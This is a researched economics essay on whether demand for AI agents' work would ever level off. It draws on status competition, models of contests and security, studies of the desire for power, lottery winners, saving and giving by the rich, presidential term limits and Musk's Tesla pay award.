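Alex Imas, one of the economists behind the exclusion experiments, opens his essay *What will be scarce?* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) with the example of Starbucks. Making coffee is easy to automate, and the company had been cutting staff and adding machines. It then decided this was a mistake, hired more baristas and brought back ceramic cups and handwritten notes. Imas argues that even if machines can make almost everything, people will still pay for goods and services that they value partly because a human is involved. But the example relies on one company's account of its own decision, and better seats may have mattered as much as the baristas.

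Imas described a better test when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Trammell in 2026. People in an experiment paid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued a print by a person much more highly than one by an AI system. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell sharply, while the price of the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks buyers of the single print felt a connection with the artist. Exclusivity alone doesn't explain the result, because a unique AI print is just as exclusive. People may want human work for reasons that have little to do with rank, and that desire may be easier to satisfy.

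Trammell doubted in the interview that spending would move mainly to human services. Returning to his Mongolian example, he suggested that economists there might have expected people with enough horses to spend the rest of their money on singers, but singers still receive a tiny share of spending. He expects new machine-made goods to keep that share small, though he said they might not. Imas agreed that it could stay small if the variety of machine-made goods grew fast enough, but stressed that economists don't have the data to know.

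Live entertainment illustrates Imas's side. Fortune (2026) reports that a record 159 million people went to Live Nation's shows in 2025 and that the company's revenue passed $25 billion, while recorded and machine-made entertainment was getting cheaper. But higher incomes or popular tours could also explain the record, and people go to concerts partly because they like the music.

If the thought experiment is right and people compete for human time, they could still have a use for AI agents. Human time would be scarce in the same way as the seafront houses, so families who wanted the same 100 tutors would try to out-earn each other, and agents could help them do that. The families would put more and more agents to work, but the number of children with a tutor would stay the same.

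### Choosing another ladder

Besides joining a smaller group, people can avoid a contest by caring about something else. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a man in a remote mountain village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while everyone else can sink only one. The man thinks he is very good at basketball until a professional star arrives. Nozick concluded that people judge how well they do something by how well others do it, so removing one kind of inequality would lead them to care more about another. He thought the best protection for self-esteem was a society with no agreed ranking of what matters, where people could find things they did well and cared about.

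*Status Pivoting* (2020) reports that people who compare badly with someone richer often turn to another area of life where they think they do better, and display their success there. People also seem to compete mainly within their own social and professional circles, so someone who could never compete on wealth can still gain status in another way. Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, observes that a junior academic isn't intensely envious of a hedge fund manager.

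More status competitions let more people win, but they don't necessarily reduce total effort. In the Tullock model, 100 people competing for one prize worth 100 put in effort worth 99 in total. If they split into 20 groups of five and care only a twentieth as much about being first in their group, total effort falls to 80. But if they care as much about being first in a small group as about being first among all 100, it rises to 1,600. They are still better off, even though they work far harder, because each now has a one-in-five chance of winning instead of one in a hundred. Small groups therefore limit demand only if people care less about winning in them, or if they compete over things that take little effort.

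Whether having many status ladders reduces demand for AI agents also depends on what earns status on each one. An agent is little help to someone who wants her running club to admire her times, but it could help a great deal if she wanted to have the most popular history blog.

Some contests are also hard to leave. Parents who don't care how they compare with their neighbours may still have to outbid them for a house near the best school. Seeking status in some other area protects the parents' self-esteem but doesn't get their child into the school.

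### Winning status through generosity or restraint

Competition for status could also lead people to give things away or consume less. In the interview with Patel, Imas pointed out that greedy industrialists of the past built libraries, and argued that people usually accumulate wealth partly to be admired. *Why You’ll Never Win the Status Game*, a newsletter from The Profile about a book by the journalist Will Storr, gives the more modest example of running a marathon to raise money for breast cancer research. The finding that people give more when others are watching also supports the idea that generosity can bring status.

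But generosity can also become a contest. At potlatches on the north-west coast of North America, chiefs competed for rank by giving away huge quantities of goods, and sometimes by destroying them. If two billionaires compete to be known as the greater benefactor, they may demand as much from their AI agents as they would if they were competing over yachts. Other people may benefit a great deal, which is a good reason to prefer this kind of contest, but there is still no natural limit to what the billionaires demand.

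Restraint is a more promising limit on status competition, because consumption can't fall below zero. But a rich woman who drives an old car gains admiration for it only if people know she could afford a new one, so she may have to acquire the wealth first. Restraint also depends on what her group admires. Groups give less status to people who seem to want it, which encourages people to hold back but may also lead them to compete in ways that others can't see.

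### Taxes, rules and agreements

If rivals can't stop competing on their own, someone else can make competing more expensive or limit what they are allowed to do. A tax reverses the effect of cheap agents. Suppose each study costs the two architects 0.1 to produce and the city adds a tax of 0.9 per study. Each architect goes back to producing 25. They still spend 50 between them, but 45 of that is tax, which the city can spend elsewhere or return to residents. The city loses only 450 studies that nobody needed, and each architect's odds of winning stay the same.

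*Keeping Up with "The Joneses"* shows that a higher cost of consumption can make people better off when they compare themselves with others. Hopkins finds that when people want to be ahead of others, a coordinated plan for how much everyone consumes can benefit all of them. If people dislike inequality instead, the best plan makes the rich worse off, so they would have reason to oppose it.

These results come from models. A real tax has to distinguish wasteful competition from useful work, even though the same agents might produce both a redundant design study and a fire-safety check. Rivals may also move their work to a place without the tax.

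The jury could more simply accept only ten studies from each architect. Such rules work well where an organiser controls the prize and can see what competitors do. Since 2021, Formula One has capped most of what teams can spend on their cars, and its governing body fined Red Bull, a leading team, $7 million for exceeding the cap in the first year. Chess tournaments similarly forbid players to use computers, which can beat any human.

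Without an organiser, rivals have to make their own agreement to limit effort, which is harder to keep when effort is cheap. Suppose the architects agree to produce only 2.5 studies' worth of work each. When a study costs 1, each expects to gain 47.5 by keeping the agreement, but an architect who secretly produces about 13 studies expects to gain 71. When a study costs 0.1, the expected gain is 49.75 from keeping the agreement and about 90 from secretly producing 47.5 studies. The extra gain from cheating therefore rises from about 23 to about 40. Cheating may also be harder to detect, since work by software agents leaves fewer outward signs than a new racing car or a crowded drawing office.

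A competitor who is far enough ahead may refuse any agreement that gives both sides an equal chance. Corchón shows that with equal costs, a competitor who values the prize more than about 2.4 times as much as her rival does better by competing than by accepting a coin toss. The same is true if they value the prize equally and her rival's costs are more than about 2.4 times hers. When only A had cheap agents, she could expect to gain 83 by competing, compared with 50 from a coin toss. She would have good reason to agree to a limit before she gained her advantage, or after B had caught up, but very little while she was ahead.

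## Power, security and large projects as sources of open-ended demand

An architect who is ahead may refuse a truce because she expects to win or because she fears her rival will break it. Fear of losing what they have can make people want more even if they don't care about winning. Some people like power for its own sake, and others have projects so large that they could always use more resources. None of these motives depends on consumption or rank.

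### Security

The English philosopher Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He allowed that some people hope for greater pleasures or can't be content with moderate power, but he attributed much of the desire to insecurity. Even someone who would be content with what he has can't be sure of keeping it unless he acquires more.

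Hobbes's argument begins with a modest aim, which is to have a contented life and be sure that it will last. In a later chapter, he adds that people are roughly equal in ability, so they have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want. When two of them want something that only one can have, they become enemies. A farmer with a good plot of land may be able to hold off any single attacker, but several may join forces to drive him out, so he needs more strength than farming requires. His neighbours can't tell whether he will use it only for defence, so they arm themselves too. He then needs even more strength, although he still wants only to keep his plot.

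A simple model shows when this process stops. Suppose that each party needs 10 units of strength against thieves and accidents, plus s units for every unit that its rivals could send against it. If all the parties are equally strong, and each has r rivals who might join forces, each needs x = 10 + s × r × x. As long as s × r is below 1, this gives

x = 10/(1 − s × r)

The number s is small when defence is easy, and 0 when rivals can't attack at all.

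| Strength needed per unit of rivals' strength (s) | One rival | Two rivals together | Three rivals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 50 | no limit |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

In the bottom row, a party whose rival has 10 units wants 20, the rival then wants 30, and neither ever has enough. At s = 0.4, two parties stop wanting more at less than 17 units each, but four parties never stop if each has to fear the other three combined.

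Cheaper AI agents wouldn't change the finite amounts in the table, because the parties stop once they feel safe. Where there is no limit, only cost holds them back, so cheaper agents would let them go further. Agents could also change s, which would fall if they were better at repairing weaknesses in their principal's software than at finding them in other people's, and rise if the reverse were true.

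The process could end if rivals lost the ability to attack, or if the parties got protection they trusted. Hobbes wanted the second, from a ruler strong enough to keep everyone else in awe. People in countries with honest police and courts already have more or less this kind of protection. They buy locks and insurance, but they don't build up forces of their own when a neighbour gets rich.

But they have to be able to trust the protector. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or wider elites. Its subjects would then have less reason to trust it and more reason to want power of their own.

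Rulers have nobody above them to protect them. Hobbes observed that even kings, who have the most power, work to secure it, and that once they have, they want something new, such as fame, ease or admiration. So the desire for security is most likely to be open-ended among the people and institutions at the top, and satisfying it may only make room for other desires.

### Control over one's own life and over other people's

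People may also value power for its own sake. To illustrate how quickly extra power loses its value, Bostrom and colleagues suggested that most people would rather have guaranteed power over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten lives. That preference is believable, but it doesn't show diminishing returns, because people may simply value power over their own life more than power over someone else's.

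Suppose a woman values control of her own life at 1 and control of each other person's life at 0.5, however many people she already controls. Her desire for power over others therefore has no diminishing returns. She can have guaranteed control of her own life or a 10% chance of controlling ten lives, including her own. Winning the gamble is worth 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 to her, so a 10% chance of winning is worth 0.55, and she chooses the guarantee, as Bostrom and colleagues would expect. But she would take the gamble if it offered a hundred lives, since a 10% chance of those is worth 5.05, and she would value control of a million even more.

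A better test would first guarantee everyone control of their own life. It would then offer a choice between certain power over one other person and a 10% chance of power over ten others. Someone who valued each additional person less would take the certain option, while the woman in the example wouldn't care which she got. Many people would presumably want neither, because they think it wrong to control other people or don't want the responsibility.

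Bostrom and colleagues use the example to argue for distributing power widely, with each person guaranteed some control over their own life. That conclusion still holds, because it requires only that people care a great deal about running their own lives. But the example doesn't show whether people who already have that control will stop wanting power over others.

Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016), in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, separated the desire for power as influence over other people from the desire for power as autonomy, which means freedom from their influence. They ran nine studies, some of them experiments, with participants in Europe, the United States and India. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, but experiencing it as influence did not predict how much they wanted it. Gaining autonomy also satisfied the desire for power, while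 gaining influence did not.

Lammers and colleagues conclude that people want power so that they can control their own lives. If so, the desire for power has a natural limit, because nobody can have more than full control of their own life. This supports the optimist better than the ten-lives example does.

Influence may have failed to satisfy the desire for power because these people didn't want influence or, less comfortingly, because those who did want it wanted more once they had some. The first explanation fits the other results better, but a minority who always want more influence could easily go unnoticed in an average. Autonomy can also depend on influence. A man whose neighbours threaten him may need some control over them to run his own life, which is the farmer's problem again.

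*The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Arizona that removed autonomy from the choice. Two players each started with $12.30, and the first could spend up to $2 of her money on the power to change the other's earnings. In one round, for example, each dollar she spent let her raise or lower the other's earnings by up to a dollar. The other player could do nothing in return. The first player's earnings depended only on how much she spent, so she had no selfish financial reason to buy any power.

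Even so, about three-quarters of the participants bought power in at least two of the 11 rounds. Many bought more than they used. For example, someone might pay a dollar and then change the other player's earnings by 50 cents, which would have cost only 50 cents. When Gidseg later offered them a plain choice between the outcome they had paid for and $12.30 for each player, some preferred the $12.30. Many also paid as much for control over the other player's points, which had no cash value, as for control over money. How much the other player would learn about the decision made no difference, so participants seem to have enjoyed having options more than being known to have them.

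People used their power in very different ways. Of all participants, 28% bought power repeatedly and never lowered the other player's earnings, 10% bought it repeatedly and never raised them, and 37% did some of each. The first group was just as willing to pay for control over worthless points as over money, so people can want power and still treat others kindly.

The results don't show that these people would seek power outside a laboratory. Buying power was almost the only thing they could do in the game, so curiosity or boredom may explain some of the purchases. The $2 limit also prevented anyone from showing a large demand for power. In an earlier experiment, which Gidseg adapted, people's willingness to pay changed when they could impose a smaller range of outcomes. But the smaller range also removed the option to raise the other person's earnings, so either change could have been responsible.

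These results conflict less with those of Lammers and colleagues than they seem to. Most people may want positions of power mainly for the autonomy and still be willing to pay a dollar or so for control over someone else. Neither set of studies shows how much power people would want if they already had a great deal.

Power may also make people want other things more strongly. In a review of the research, the psychologist Guinote describes power as intensifying desire and making people pursue their goals more vigorously in areas they think important. So a person who has all the power she wants could keep asking for more of whatever her other goals require.

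### Projects that can always use more

Most consumption benefits one person, who has one body and 24 hours in a day. Large projects can avoid this limit. Recovering from malaria matters as much to the thousandth patient as it did to the first. A donor who cares about the patients for their own sake therefore has little reason to value the thousandth cure less, and her η for cures may be close to zero. But a donor who mainly wants to feel generous, or to see her name on a hospital wing, may be satisfied quite early.

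Whether a project can end depends on what its owner wants. The effort to eradicate smallpox reached its goal, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Relieving all suffering is possible in principle, but that goal is remote, particularly for someone who counts animals as well as people. Creating as many happy lives as possible has no end, because somebody could always add another.

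A missionary whose religion had converted everyone on Earth would be finished, at least until the next generation was born. But if two religions both aim to convert everyone, at most one can succeed, and the followers of each have to keep up with the other's efforts.

The founder of a dynasty may want only to leave his grandchildren comfortable, and a trust fund can do that. Even the biblical promise of descendants as numerous as the stars is modest if it counts only the 5,000 or so visible ones. But if he wants his family to still be powerful in 500 years, he has to prepare for rivals who don't exist yet, and he will never know whether he has done enough.

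Settling space offers the most room for demand to grow. Bostrom and colleagues cite estimates that self-replicating probes could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars if no other civilisation is in the way. These stars might support something like 10^35 human lives over the remaining life of the universe. This depends on technology that nobody has, and most of the benefit would come after an extremely long wait, so few people today would give up much for it. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that more people might be willing to wait if they expected medical advances to let them live to see some of the results.

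### Whether selfish wants would run out first

Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, doubts that most people would put AI to work on grand moral projects. If engineers learn how to make AI systems pursue the goals people give them, he expects people to use the systems mainly to increase their own consumption. As evidence, he cites the typical American household, which spent only 3.1% of its budget on gifts and charity in 2019.

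Barnett posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter thought that selfish desires would be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was much richer, and that moral aims would come to dominate because they can absorb far more resources. In a related discussion, the commenter imagined each person owning a large part of a solar system and asked why less than 1% of it couldn't meet 99% of their selfish desires. The commenter admitted that this might be a failure of imagination and treated status as a separate worry. Barnett replied that people are already much richer than their ancestors, yet it isn't obvious that they give away a larger share of their income.

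Household budgets can't settle this disagreement. Suppose a woman's utility from her own consumption is logarithmic, and she also values some cause in direct proportion to the money it receives, but so little that she gives nothing until she is spending $1 million a year on herself. With an income of $10 million a year she gives 90%, and with $1 billion she gives 99.9%. Nobody could have predicted this from her budget when her income was $50,000.

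The 3.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of what extremely rich people would do. Barnett's historical comparison is more relevant, since it suggests that the threshold, if there is one, is well above ordinary modern incomes. If companies keep inventing new things for people to buy, as Trammell's work on new goods suggests, the threshold may also keep rising, and people may never reach it.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill accept half of the commenter's argument. They expect advanced AI to make the people who decide how society develops millions or even billions of times richer than people today. If those people deliberately choose how to use the resources of space, most of the resources will go to the wants whose returns diminish most slowly.

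But Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why those wants must be moral. Someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000 copies. He could want more and more shrines to himself, or more galaxy-sized works of art than his rival. He could also want to own galaxies for their own sake. MacAskill compares this to collecting stamps in his summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* Moorhouse and MacAskill add that even billionaires give away only a modest share of their income.

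The examples show that selfish wants could be open-ended, but not that many people would have such wants. A longer life is a more ordinary want than shrines or galaxies, and it could also be open-ended. In another online debate, about whether money will still matter once AI can do all human work, one participant argued that owning a whole planet would do little more for a person than owning half of one. Another replied that it would matter if the extra half let him live twice as long. A third expected people to spend their money on becoming healthier, more energetic and more intelligent.

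Longer life is probably the best example of a selfish want that is hard to satisfy, since many people already pay a great deal for a few more years. But most participants in the research on ideal lives did not aspire to an extremely long life. They may have imagined spending the extra years in old age, and might answer differently if they expected to stay young.

Wants about society as a whole also came up in the same debate. Some people want future generations to have as good a chance of shaping the world as their own generation had. Others want hard work to be rewarded, or would hate to live in a society where nobody could rise or fall. None of these wants is for personal consumption, but they don't require endless resources either. Good laws could do much to meet them.

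### What remains when other wants are met

If people first stop spending more on the wants that lose value fastest, a person's main aim at very high levels of wealth may be something she hardly cares about now. Suppose another woman cares ten times as much about charity as about her own consumption, with logarithmic utility for both. She also values shrines to herself in direct proportion to their cost, but so slightly that she builds the first one only when her income passes $11 million a year. Until then, she gives ten-elevenths of her income to charity, and her friends consider her exceptionally generous. Above $11 million, she still spends $1 million on herself and $10 million on charity, but she spends the rest on shrines. With the same values and an income of $1 billion a year, she spends 98.9% of it on shrines.

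The numbers are artificial, and few people have preferences as steady as hers. But the example shows that once a person's selfish wants are met, she is left with whichever of her aims is hardest to satisfy, and that aim may not be moderate or good.

That aim could also be benevolent. If she had wanted vaccines instead of shrines, everyone else would be much better off, but she would ask just as much of her AI agents. Good intentions may even make a principal harder to restrain. A man who believes that his ideology will save humanity has a stronger reason to override other people's objections than a man who wants another shrine.

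Demand can also continue after people stop working, since how much people ask of AI agents is a separate question from how hard they strive themselves. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what would give life meaning in a "solved world", where advanced AI has made human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose. People in such a world would not have to do anything, but they could still want a great deal done. Someone who wanted to settle space would leave the work to AI agents, while someone who wanted to climb a mountain by their own strength might train for years and ask their agents for almost nothing.

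Bostrom also supposes that human nature would become fully malleable. People might then choose to be content with what they had, which would satiate them more reliably than wealth. But someone who wanted to end malaria would have a good reason to refuse, because the disease would keep killing people after she stopped caring about it. Someone who only wanted a bigger house would lose nothing he would later miss. If many people in his position chose contentment, the remaining demand would come increasingly from people with causes.

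Open-ended aims need not bring people into conflict. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine environmentalists who want to preserve nature on Earth and utilitarians who want to spread happiness as widely as possible. The environmentalists could keep the Earth and the utilitarians could have the distant galaxies, so both would get most of what they wanted. Similarly, people who want resources soon can trade with people who are willing to wait.

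MacAskill worries that such bargains will be harder to find once everyone's easily satisfied wants are met. Many groups might then value each extra star about as much as the last, and any star one group used would be unavailable to the others. Barnett's commenter feared that wars, races and extravagant displays could use up much of the available resources. Barnett thought this unlikely, because competition in the past has more often led to inventions that increased total resources.

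The total would be enormous in this case, but still finite. Sharing the reachable stars equally among everyone now alive would give each person at most about 12 billion, while the Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion. Two people who each wanted as many galaxies as possible would therefore have to compete with everyone else even for their first one.

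## Who comes to direct large resources, and how they behave

No one has yet controlled resources on the scale of galaxies, but many people have gained money or power, and their behavior afterward is better evidence than what others say they would do. Surveys of the public also don't fully capture the people who direct large companies, fortunes and governments, who are few and not a random sample of the population.

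### What lottery winners do

Early lottery studies tested whether winners were happier, while later ones, with far more winners, have measured how much they work. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, used official records to follow about 200,000 Swedish players. It compared people who had the same chance of a prize, such as subscribers with the same number of tickets in the same draw.

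A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, lowered a winner's yearly earnings by about 5.5% of the sample average. The drop came almost at once and lasted more than ten years. Winners worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and the share in work fell by about two percentage points. They were no more likely than other players to change employer or occupation. This is a small response, given that a million kronor was nearly six years of disposable income for a typical Swede in 2000.

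Americans cut their earnings more than Swedes do when their wealth rises. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) uses tax records from 1999 to 2016 and finds that households earned about $2.30 a year less for every extra $100 of wealth. In Sweden the figure was about $1.10 for each winner, and a little more with the winner's spouse included. The gap remained when Golosov and colleagues measured earnings and prizes the same way in both countries, and they warn against applying one country's results to another.

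They also found that higher-income households reduced their earnings more. For every extra $100, households in the top quarter of incomes earned $3.10 a year less, and households in the bottom quarter $1.30 less. Diminishing marginal utility predicts this, but part of the difference arises because people with higher wages lose more pay for each hour they don't work. Someone on $60 an hour who earns $3.10 less works about three minutes less, while someone on $15 an hour who earns $1.30 less works about five minutes less.

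Ordinary people who get richer work less, but they don't ask for less. For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, American households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings, and spent 60 cents more, partly on other people's work. Spending is a better guide than earnings to how much a principal will ask of AI agents, because the agents do the work.

Few of these lottery winners became rich enough to direct large resources. The largest lump sum in the Swedish data was five million kronor, or about $700,000. The winners also got their money just by buying a ticket or opening a savings account, so the data show how money affects fairly typical people. Most founders and presidents, by contrast, competed for their positions.

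### Why the rich keep saving

Many people with very high incomes save their surplus rather than earning less or giving it away, as they would if their wants levelled off completely. The economists Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes reported in 1996, and in more detail in 2004, that American households with higher lifetime incomes save a larger share of their income.

Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argues that the richest households save more than they or their heirs could have any plan to spend. His explanation is that they want wealth itself, or something that comes with owning it. In his model, a person with lifetime resources w spends c on herself and still owns w − c at the end. In the version he solves, her utility is

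u = −1/c + ln(1 + w − c)

The first term gives her an η of 2 for consumption. The second is the value of the wealth she keeps, which loses value more slowly as it grows. She divides her money so that the last dollar is worth the same in either use, which gives

c = (√(5 + 4w) − 1)/2

When w is 1 or less, she spends everything. Carroll's units are arbitrary, and the table sets one unit at $2 million.

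| Lifetime resources | Spent on herself | Share she keeps |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $2 million | 0% |
| $10 million | $4 million | 60% |
| $218 million | $20 million | 91% |
| $20.2 billion | $200 million | 99% |

She has the same preferences in every row, but a researcher who studied her in the top row would conclude that she cared only about consumption.

The main rival to Carroll's explanation is that rich people save for their own old age. If so, they should buy annuities, which pay an income until the owner dies, or at least run down their wealth as they get older. American households over 65 held about 55% of their wealth in what Carroll counts as annuities, including pensions and their homes. The richest 1% held only about 10% that way, and surveys showed no clear fall in their wealth after 65.

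Carroll also doubts that the rich save mainly for their children. In a 1992 survey, only 2% of the richest 1% called leaving an inheritance their most important reason to save, and only 4% put it among their top five. None of the wealthy elderly people without children said that they usually spent more than their income, but the surveys included very few such people. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes concluded in 2004 that bequests and saving against emergencies could explain why saving rises with income. Most of the households they studied were much less rich than the people on the Forbes list, for whom Carroll's argument is strongest. Economists increasingly build the desire for wealth into their models, as Luo, Nie and Zou note in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality* (2021), though perhaps partly for convenience.

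Some of the saving may not come from a desire for more wealth. When a founder's shares rise, she becomes richer without doing anything, and selling them would mean paying tax and losing voting power. Carroll calculates that Bill Gates, with $40 billion and a 10% return, would have had to spend over $10 million a day to stop getting richer. He also notes that estates, art and sports teams are assets, so when a billionaire buys a football club, the purchase counts as saving in the statistics, even though he may have bought it for pleasure.

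Carroll admits that his model can't distinguish between motives. A person who wants power, one who wants to beat his rivals and one who plans to endow a university will all keep accumulating, but they would give AI agents very different tasks. A widow who leaves $5 billion in an index fund for thirty years also saves nearly everything, but she directs almost none of it and might give agents no tasks at all.

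Founders who could have stopped have made similarly mixed choices. Carroll quotes a historian as saying that Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson both promised themselves they would retire at a certain level of wealth, then carried on past it. Carnegie did sell his steel company in 1901 and gave away over 90% of his fortune before he died. Tom Anderson, who co-founded Myspace, left a few years after its sale and took up travel photography. Elon Musk put most of what he made from the sale of PayPal into new companies. These stories can't show how common each choice is, because the public hears much more about the founders who start again. But when founders retire, someone else takes their place among the people who direct large resources.

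### How much billionaires give away

In Forethought's summary of *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill says that billionaires give barely a larger share of their wealth to charity than the middle class does. The best-known test of billionaires' giving is the Giving Pledge, which Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Signatories promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills (Lutz 2025).

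*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the pledge's results for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank. According to Fortune (2026), it found that John and Laura Arnold were the only living couple among the 57 original signatories to have given away half their wealth. The Institute for Policy Studies (2025) reports that 32 of the original American signatories were still billionaires, and that their wealth had risen by 283% since they signed, or 166% after inflation.

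If that growth took 15 years, it averaged about 6.7% a year in real terms, even after their gifts. To hold their wealth steady, they would have had to give away about $67 million more a year for every billion they owned. But the figure leaves out signatories who are no longer billionaires, including any who gave their fortunes away. Signatories can also fulfill the pledge through their wills, so a living billionaire who hasn't yet given half has not broken it.

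The most generous donors differ widely in how much of their fortunes they have given away, according to Forbes estimates quoted by Fortune. The financier George Soros, who never signed the pledge, has given away more than $32 billion, or 76% of his fortune. Buffett has given more than $60 billion, but that is only 30% of his. These percentages are lifetime gifts divided by the sum of those gifts and remaining wealth, so they fall when the remaining wealth grows. If someone with $2 billion gives away half and the remaining $1 billion then grows to $4 billion, the percentage falls from 50% to 20%.

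To compare billionaires' giving with other people's, we need to measure both in the same way. Suppose a household spends $60,000 a year and gives away 3.1% of that, Barnett's figure for the typical American household, counting gifts to relatives and friends. Over 40 years it gives about $74,000. If it ends up with $200,000 in savings and property, it has given away 27% by Forbes's method, close to Buffett's share. Buffett is one of the most generous billionaires, so MacAskill's remark seems about right for most of them. It is wrong about Soros, the Arnolds and a few others, some of whom are very rich.

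The remark is weaker evidence about whether wants level off. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) reports that almost 80% of the original signatories' gifts went to their own foundations. Carroll quotes the railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt, who thought that giving away surplus money meant giving away control, but a donor who runs her own foundation keeps much of the control. If she sets AI agents to work on vaccines, she is still a principal with an open-ended goal. Buffett has given most of his donations to a foundation he doesn't run, so he has also given up control over how that money is used.

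People who intend to give their money away later may also look as if they intend to keep it all. If a fortune grows by 7% a year after inflation, its owner can give about twice as much by waiting ten years. That is a reasonable case for waiting, but it will be equally strong ten years later. Some donors do stop waiting, such as Gates, who has committed to giving the vast majority of his assets to charity over the next 20 years, sooner than he had planned.

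Several founders of AI companies have made similar promises. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that all of its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, and Musk signed it in 2012. The original signatories' record is a reason for caution about all these promises. If the founders keep them, a great deal of money will go to causes, and the desire to advance a cause is harder to satisfy than the desire for houses.

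### Presidents who reach their term limits

Many presidents have to decide whether they have had enough power, because their constitutions set a date for them to leave, whereas wealthy people face no such deadline. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 of these departure dates in 106 countries from 2000 onwards. It counted an attempt to stay only if the president took concrete steps, so it excluded jokes and rumours.

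The study found 60 attempts by presidents to stay in power past their final term. At least a third of the presidents who reached the end of that term tried to stay, and outside the world's strongest democracies about half did. Around two-thirds of the attempts succeeded. So out of every nine presidents who reached the limit, roughly six did not try to stay, two stayed or kept control through an ally, and one tried and failed.

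In 46 of the 60 attempts to get around term limits, the leader had first come to power in a democratic election. None of the leaders simply ignored the constitution. Forty of the attempts relied on amending it, and others used a friendly court, a new constitution that restarted the count, a delayed election, or a successor whom the president expected to control. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia won the right to a second term by amendment, but the constitutional court blocked his attempt at a third.

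Presidents may want to stay in office for reasons other than a desire for unlimited power. A president with enemies may fear prosecution once he leaves, so, like Hobbes's farmer, he wants power for security. His party may need him to keep its own jobs. Others may believe that the country needs them, and some have evidence that the public agrees. In Rwanda, 3.6 million of about six million voters signed petitions to let Paul Kagame run again, and 98.9% of voters in a referendum approved the change. These figures are hard to trust because opposing the president there is dangerous, but many foreign observers also credited him with the country's recovery.

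Leaving office is equally hard to interpret. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay on, but said he never tried because he knew he would fail. Versteeg and colleagues count him among the presidents who made no attempt, although his ambition hadn't levelled off. Most failed attempts met widespread popular resistance, while courts stopped only one. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton, 2011) found that leaders in established democracies keep to their limits remarkably often. The simpler explanation is that they expect to fail if they try to stay, though they may also be different kinds of people from leaders elsewhere.

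More than a third of presidents would therefore have liked to stay, though probably fewer than a third want power for its own sake. The figures more strongly support a narrower conclusion, that most leaders leave office on time when the rule is clear and the public will defend it, whether or not they want to go.

### Elon Musk and a quarter of the votes

Company founders face no term limits, but they can lose control when they sell shares or when other investors outvote them. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award that could give Elon Musk, already the richest person in the world, about 424 million shares over ten years. He gets all of them only if the company meets a series of business targets and its market value rises from about $1.5 trillion at the time of the vote to $8.5 trillion. The shares would then be worth about $1 trillion, and he would hold at least a quarter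 of the company.

Musk said he wanted the votes more than the money. In January 2024, he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. He thought that share would give him influence but still let others overrule him. Without that share, he said he would rather build such products elsewhere. On a call with investors in October 2025, he said he wasn't going to spend the money, and that he didn't want to build a "robot army" if shareholders could then remove him.

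He had good reason to describe his motives this way, because he was asking other shareholders for an enormous sum and wanting control sounds better than wanting money. But in 2024 he had said he would accept shares with extra votes instead, which someone who only wanted money would not have suggested. He said he had heard that Delaware law ruled this out for a company already on the stock market. His explanation also fits the finding of Lammers and colleagues that people want power mainly to keep others from controlling them.

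Musk could reach a quarter of the votes and then stop seeking more, but he intends to make Tesla itself much larger. A quarter of the company was worth about $375 billion when shareholders approved the award, and would be worth more than $2 trillion if Tesla met its target. He would also have influence over whatever the robots can do by then. He may be satisfied with a quarter of the votes but never with Tesla's size, and the award rewards him for pursuing both control and growth.

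One man's pay shows that a person can have no desire to consume more, or plausibly say so, and still bargain hard for more resources. We can't tell from his case alone what founders in general want.

### How selection changes the proportions

In the survey of 33 countries, between 8% and 39% of respondents wanted unlimited money, depending on the country. If people with open-ended goals are more likely than others to come to direct large resources, they will make up a larger share of that group than of the general population.

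Take 1,000 people, of whom 200 have open-ended goals. If one in 100 of the others reaches a position that directs large resources, eight of them do. If the people with open-ended goals are five times as likely to get there, ten of them do. They are 20% of the population but ten of the 18 people in charge, or 56%. In general, if p is their share of the population and they are r times as likely to reach such a position, their share at the top is

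pr/(pr + 1 − p)

| Share of the population with open-ended goals | Share at the top if r = 2 | If r = 5 | If r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 15% | 30% | 47% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 71% |
| 39% | 56% | 76% | 86% |

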